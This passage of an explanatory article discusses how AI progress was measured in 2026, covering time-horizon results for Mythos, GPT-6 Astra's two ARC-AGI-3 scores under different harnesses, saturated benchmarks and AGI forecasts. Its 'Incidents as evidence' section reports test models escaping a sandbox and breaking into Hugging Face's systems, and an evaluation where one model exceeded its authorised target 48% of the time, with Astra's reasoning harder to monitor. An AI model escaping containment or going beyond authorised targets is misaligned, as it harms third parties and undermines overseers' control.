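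AISI's result weakens one of Marcus's arguments. He wrote that METR's tasks would leave plenty of headroom if the threshold were 80% success instead of 50%. AISI used an 80% threshold on different tasks and had almost no headroom left. Mythos solved all six of AISI's longest tasks, each estimated to take eight hours or more, on every attempt. But six tasks is a small sample, and AISI has timed few people on them.

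Marcus and AISI can still both be right, because a large gain in one subject has only a small effect on an index that averages many. Suppose an index averages ten fields, and a typical new model gains one point in each. A model that gains four points in cybersecurity and one in each of the others raises the average by 1.3 points, which would look ordinary even though the model had made four times the usual progress in the field that worried the banks.

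The size of the jump also depends on which models Mythos is compared with. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, a post by Benjamin Todd from before METR's result, reported that Anthropic's own version of the ECI showed Mythos making about six months of progress in two months. Outsiders had estimated its score on Epoch AI's version at about 161, which Todd thought slightly too high. That estimate is close to the trend of 14 points a year, which would have raised the record from GPT-5's 150 in August 2025 to about 159 eight months later.

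Todd at first guessed that the figures differed because Anthropic's index contained more programming tests. A reader replied that both figures came from the same Anthropic data, which Naam had converted to compare Mythos with OpenAI's and Google's models. By that account, Mythos was a large step for Anthropic, which had been behind on the ECI, but a normal one for the industry. This does not explain AISI's result, because AISI compared Mythos with the best models from any company.

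Todd considered four explanations for the gain in programming. It could be a fluke, or it could come from an unusually large training run, as Mythos's price of about five times the usual suggests. Models might be acquiring general skills that make long tasks easier, or AI might already be speeding up Anthropic's research. He found the first two most plausible. A larger training run would make future gains arrive earlier, and Anthropic could not keep increasing its runs at that rate.

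A model could also improve without a change of name. AISI later received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which in three of ten attempts completed a second simulated attack that no model had solved before.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, at first to a limited set of organisations, with paying subscribers to follow within days. Its most widely quoted score came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple two-dimensional games without instructions, so players have to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people needed. People can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score only 48% on the public games because many people waste moves.

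The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published two results for Astra on launch day. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation gives scores at each reasoning-effort setting, on games that are not fully public.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter harness (%) |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7 | 98.6 |
| xhigh | 59.3 | 98.4 |
| high | 54.8 | 99.9 |
| medium | 38.6 | 98.4 |
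| low | 17.5 | 98.0 |
| none | 35.2 | 96.7 |

The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. With the Standard harness, Astra chooses notes to carry forward and loses any reasoning it has not written down. The Provider Adapter keeps the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses a long history into a summary. Memory mattered more than reasoning effort on this test, since Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

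OpenAI had found the same effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping the model's reasoning and condensing the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%, using a sixth as many output tokens. The official harness had been discarding Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time.

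ARC Prize treats 62.7% as the comparable figure because every company's model gets the same minimal interface. The widely shared comparison set Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that TNW's launch coverage made this mistake. A commenter in kibae's forum thread *GPT-6 Astra* quoted OpenAI's estimate that Sol would score about 30% with the harness used for Astra. If that estimate is right, the change of harness accounts for roughly 22 of the 92 points in the popular comparison.

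Astra still made a very large gain. It scored eight times as high as Sol with the Standard harness and, by OpenAI's estimate, about 70 points higher with the other harness. But a near-perfect score is weaker evidence that Astra was unique. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 99.95% with Strands' own harness, up from 30.16% with the Standard one. Strands makes the harness, so it has a reason to advertise the result.

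OpenAI has a fair argument for the higher figure, since it uses the same memory settings in ChatGPT and Codex. The 99.9% figure is probably the better guide to what Astra can do in OpenAI's products, but 62.7% is the better figure for comparing Astra with another company's model.

### From a puzzle score to "the AGI era"

Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the launch briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). He said he personally believed OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence, and left users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He also posted that ARC-AGI-3 was "now saturated", which was true only of the Provider Adapter result.

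ARC Prize called Astra a "noticeable step-function change" but declined to call it AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the world, and the foundation had said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI. It also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness, with which Astra scored less than two-thirds of the maximum. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, said the test measures only "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency", and doubted there would ever be a single test for AGI.

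Astra's other results were uneven. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 64.6% on a test of scientific work at the command line, against 22.4% for Sol, and 41.4% on a test of office automation, against 18.1%. The gains were smaller on a test of software engineering, 74.1% against 72.7%, and on one of biology, 60.3% against 59.9%. Artificial Analysis scored both models 61 on its index, five points below Claude Fable 5.1. Epoch AI gave Astra 167 on the ECI, about two points above the trend since GPT-5.

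So Astra, like Mythos, was a leap on some tests and close to the trend on average. People's impressions depended largely on which number they saw first. Fortune found, according to TNW, that OpenAI had changed five numbers in its launch post after publishing it. Fable 5.1's score on FrontierMath, for example, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points from run to run.

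### Tests that had run out

Astra scored 97.6% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath and later solved the tier's one remaining problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. By the formula behind the ECI, with a = 1, the step from Fable 5.1's original 87.8% to Astra's 97.6% is a capability gain of 1.7 units. Another gain of that size would raise the score to 99.6%, a difference of less than one problem on a set of 43.

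OpenAI's cybersecurity results contain a real example. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, Astra scored 100% and Sol 78.5%. OpenAI worried that the models might have seen these flaws in training, so it built a second version from flaws of the previous three months. On that one Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. The older test suggests a modest improvement and the newer one a sevenfold gain. (OpenAI later changed Sol's score to 11.5%, using a level of reasoning that it doesn't sell, and told Fortune that it might change it back. The gain would then be a factor of 3.4.)

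METR has the same problem with long tasks. It considers readings above 16 hours unreliable on its task suite, so its figure of "at least 16 hours" for Mythos reflects the limits of the suite as much as the model's ability. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens because they otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon, but this means its results understate what the models can do.

New results in mathematics partly substitute for access to a model, because outsiders can check a proof without having the model that found it. Astra helped to show that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers differ by at most 186, improving on the previous best bound of 240, and OpenAI published the proof. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, described a start-up whose system, running a non-public Anthropic model, proved a conjecture about quantum computers that had been open since 2008. A proof-checking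 program accepted every step. Clark said he believes "we're in the early stages of the singularity". A correct proof shows that a model succeeded once, but not how many attempts failed, and the people who choose which problems to announce have usually seen the answers first.

### Incidents as evidence

In July OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios wrote in September that worries about the pace of AI had grown louder since then. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay arguing that the industry must pace frontier development, and Altman said he agreed. No benchmark had prompted these concerns, and people could understand the break-in without knowing how to interpret a time horizon.

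An incident is a poor measure of capability, however, because it also depends on how inclined the model is to exceed its instructions and how well its developer has contained it. News reports seldom separate these factors. After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model given a hard or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. Without production safeguards, Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. Astra, the more capable model, was therefore better behaved on this test, although OpenAI also reported that its written reasoning was harder to monitor. Both findings are OpenAI's own.

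### How fast people thought AI was moving

Todd wrote that most people were debating whether AI had hit a plateau, while Silicon Valley debated whether progress was exponential or faster. People inside the companies had models that the public did not, and they also judged their own productivity generously. Anthropic's researchers said that Mythos made them four times as productive. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, put the true figure at about 1.6 times. Todd estimates that a 1.6-fold gain would speed up overall AI progress by a factor of only about 1.2, because research also needs computing power. Anthropic estimated that even a fourfold gain would not double the pace of progress.

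In the autumn Amodei claimed that progress had become drastically faster since the summer. Anthropic itself measured no sustained doubling of pace. Both can be true if "drastically" means something like 1.5 times, which would feel like a large change but be hard to establish from a few months of data. Naam replied, "Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?" and read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. OpenAI's later figures fit that reading less well, since its agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October.

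Forecasters outside the companies were far more cautious than Brockman, who was saying that AGI was arriving now. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its expert panel in April and May, during the alarm over Mythos. The median expert thought AGI was 80% likely to arrive this century. Assuming it does, the panel's median date was 2050, and superforecasters gave 2047. Much of this gap comes from differing definitions. The institute asked about a system better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, which no set of puzzle games comes close to testing. The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

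In July 2026, Metaculus's expected date for "weakly general AI" was August 2028, later than it had been in August 2025, even though the best ECI score had kept rising. The question requires one system to pass several specific tests, so better models don't bring the date closer unless somebody builds a system that can pass them all and demonstrates it. Forecasters may also have moved the date back because progress in 2025, though steady, was slower than they had expected.
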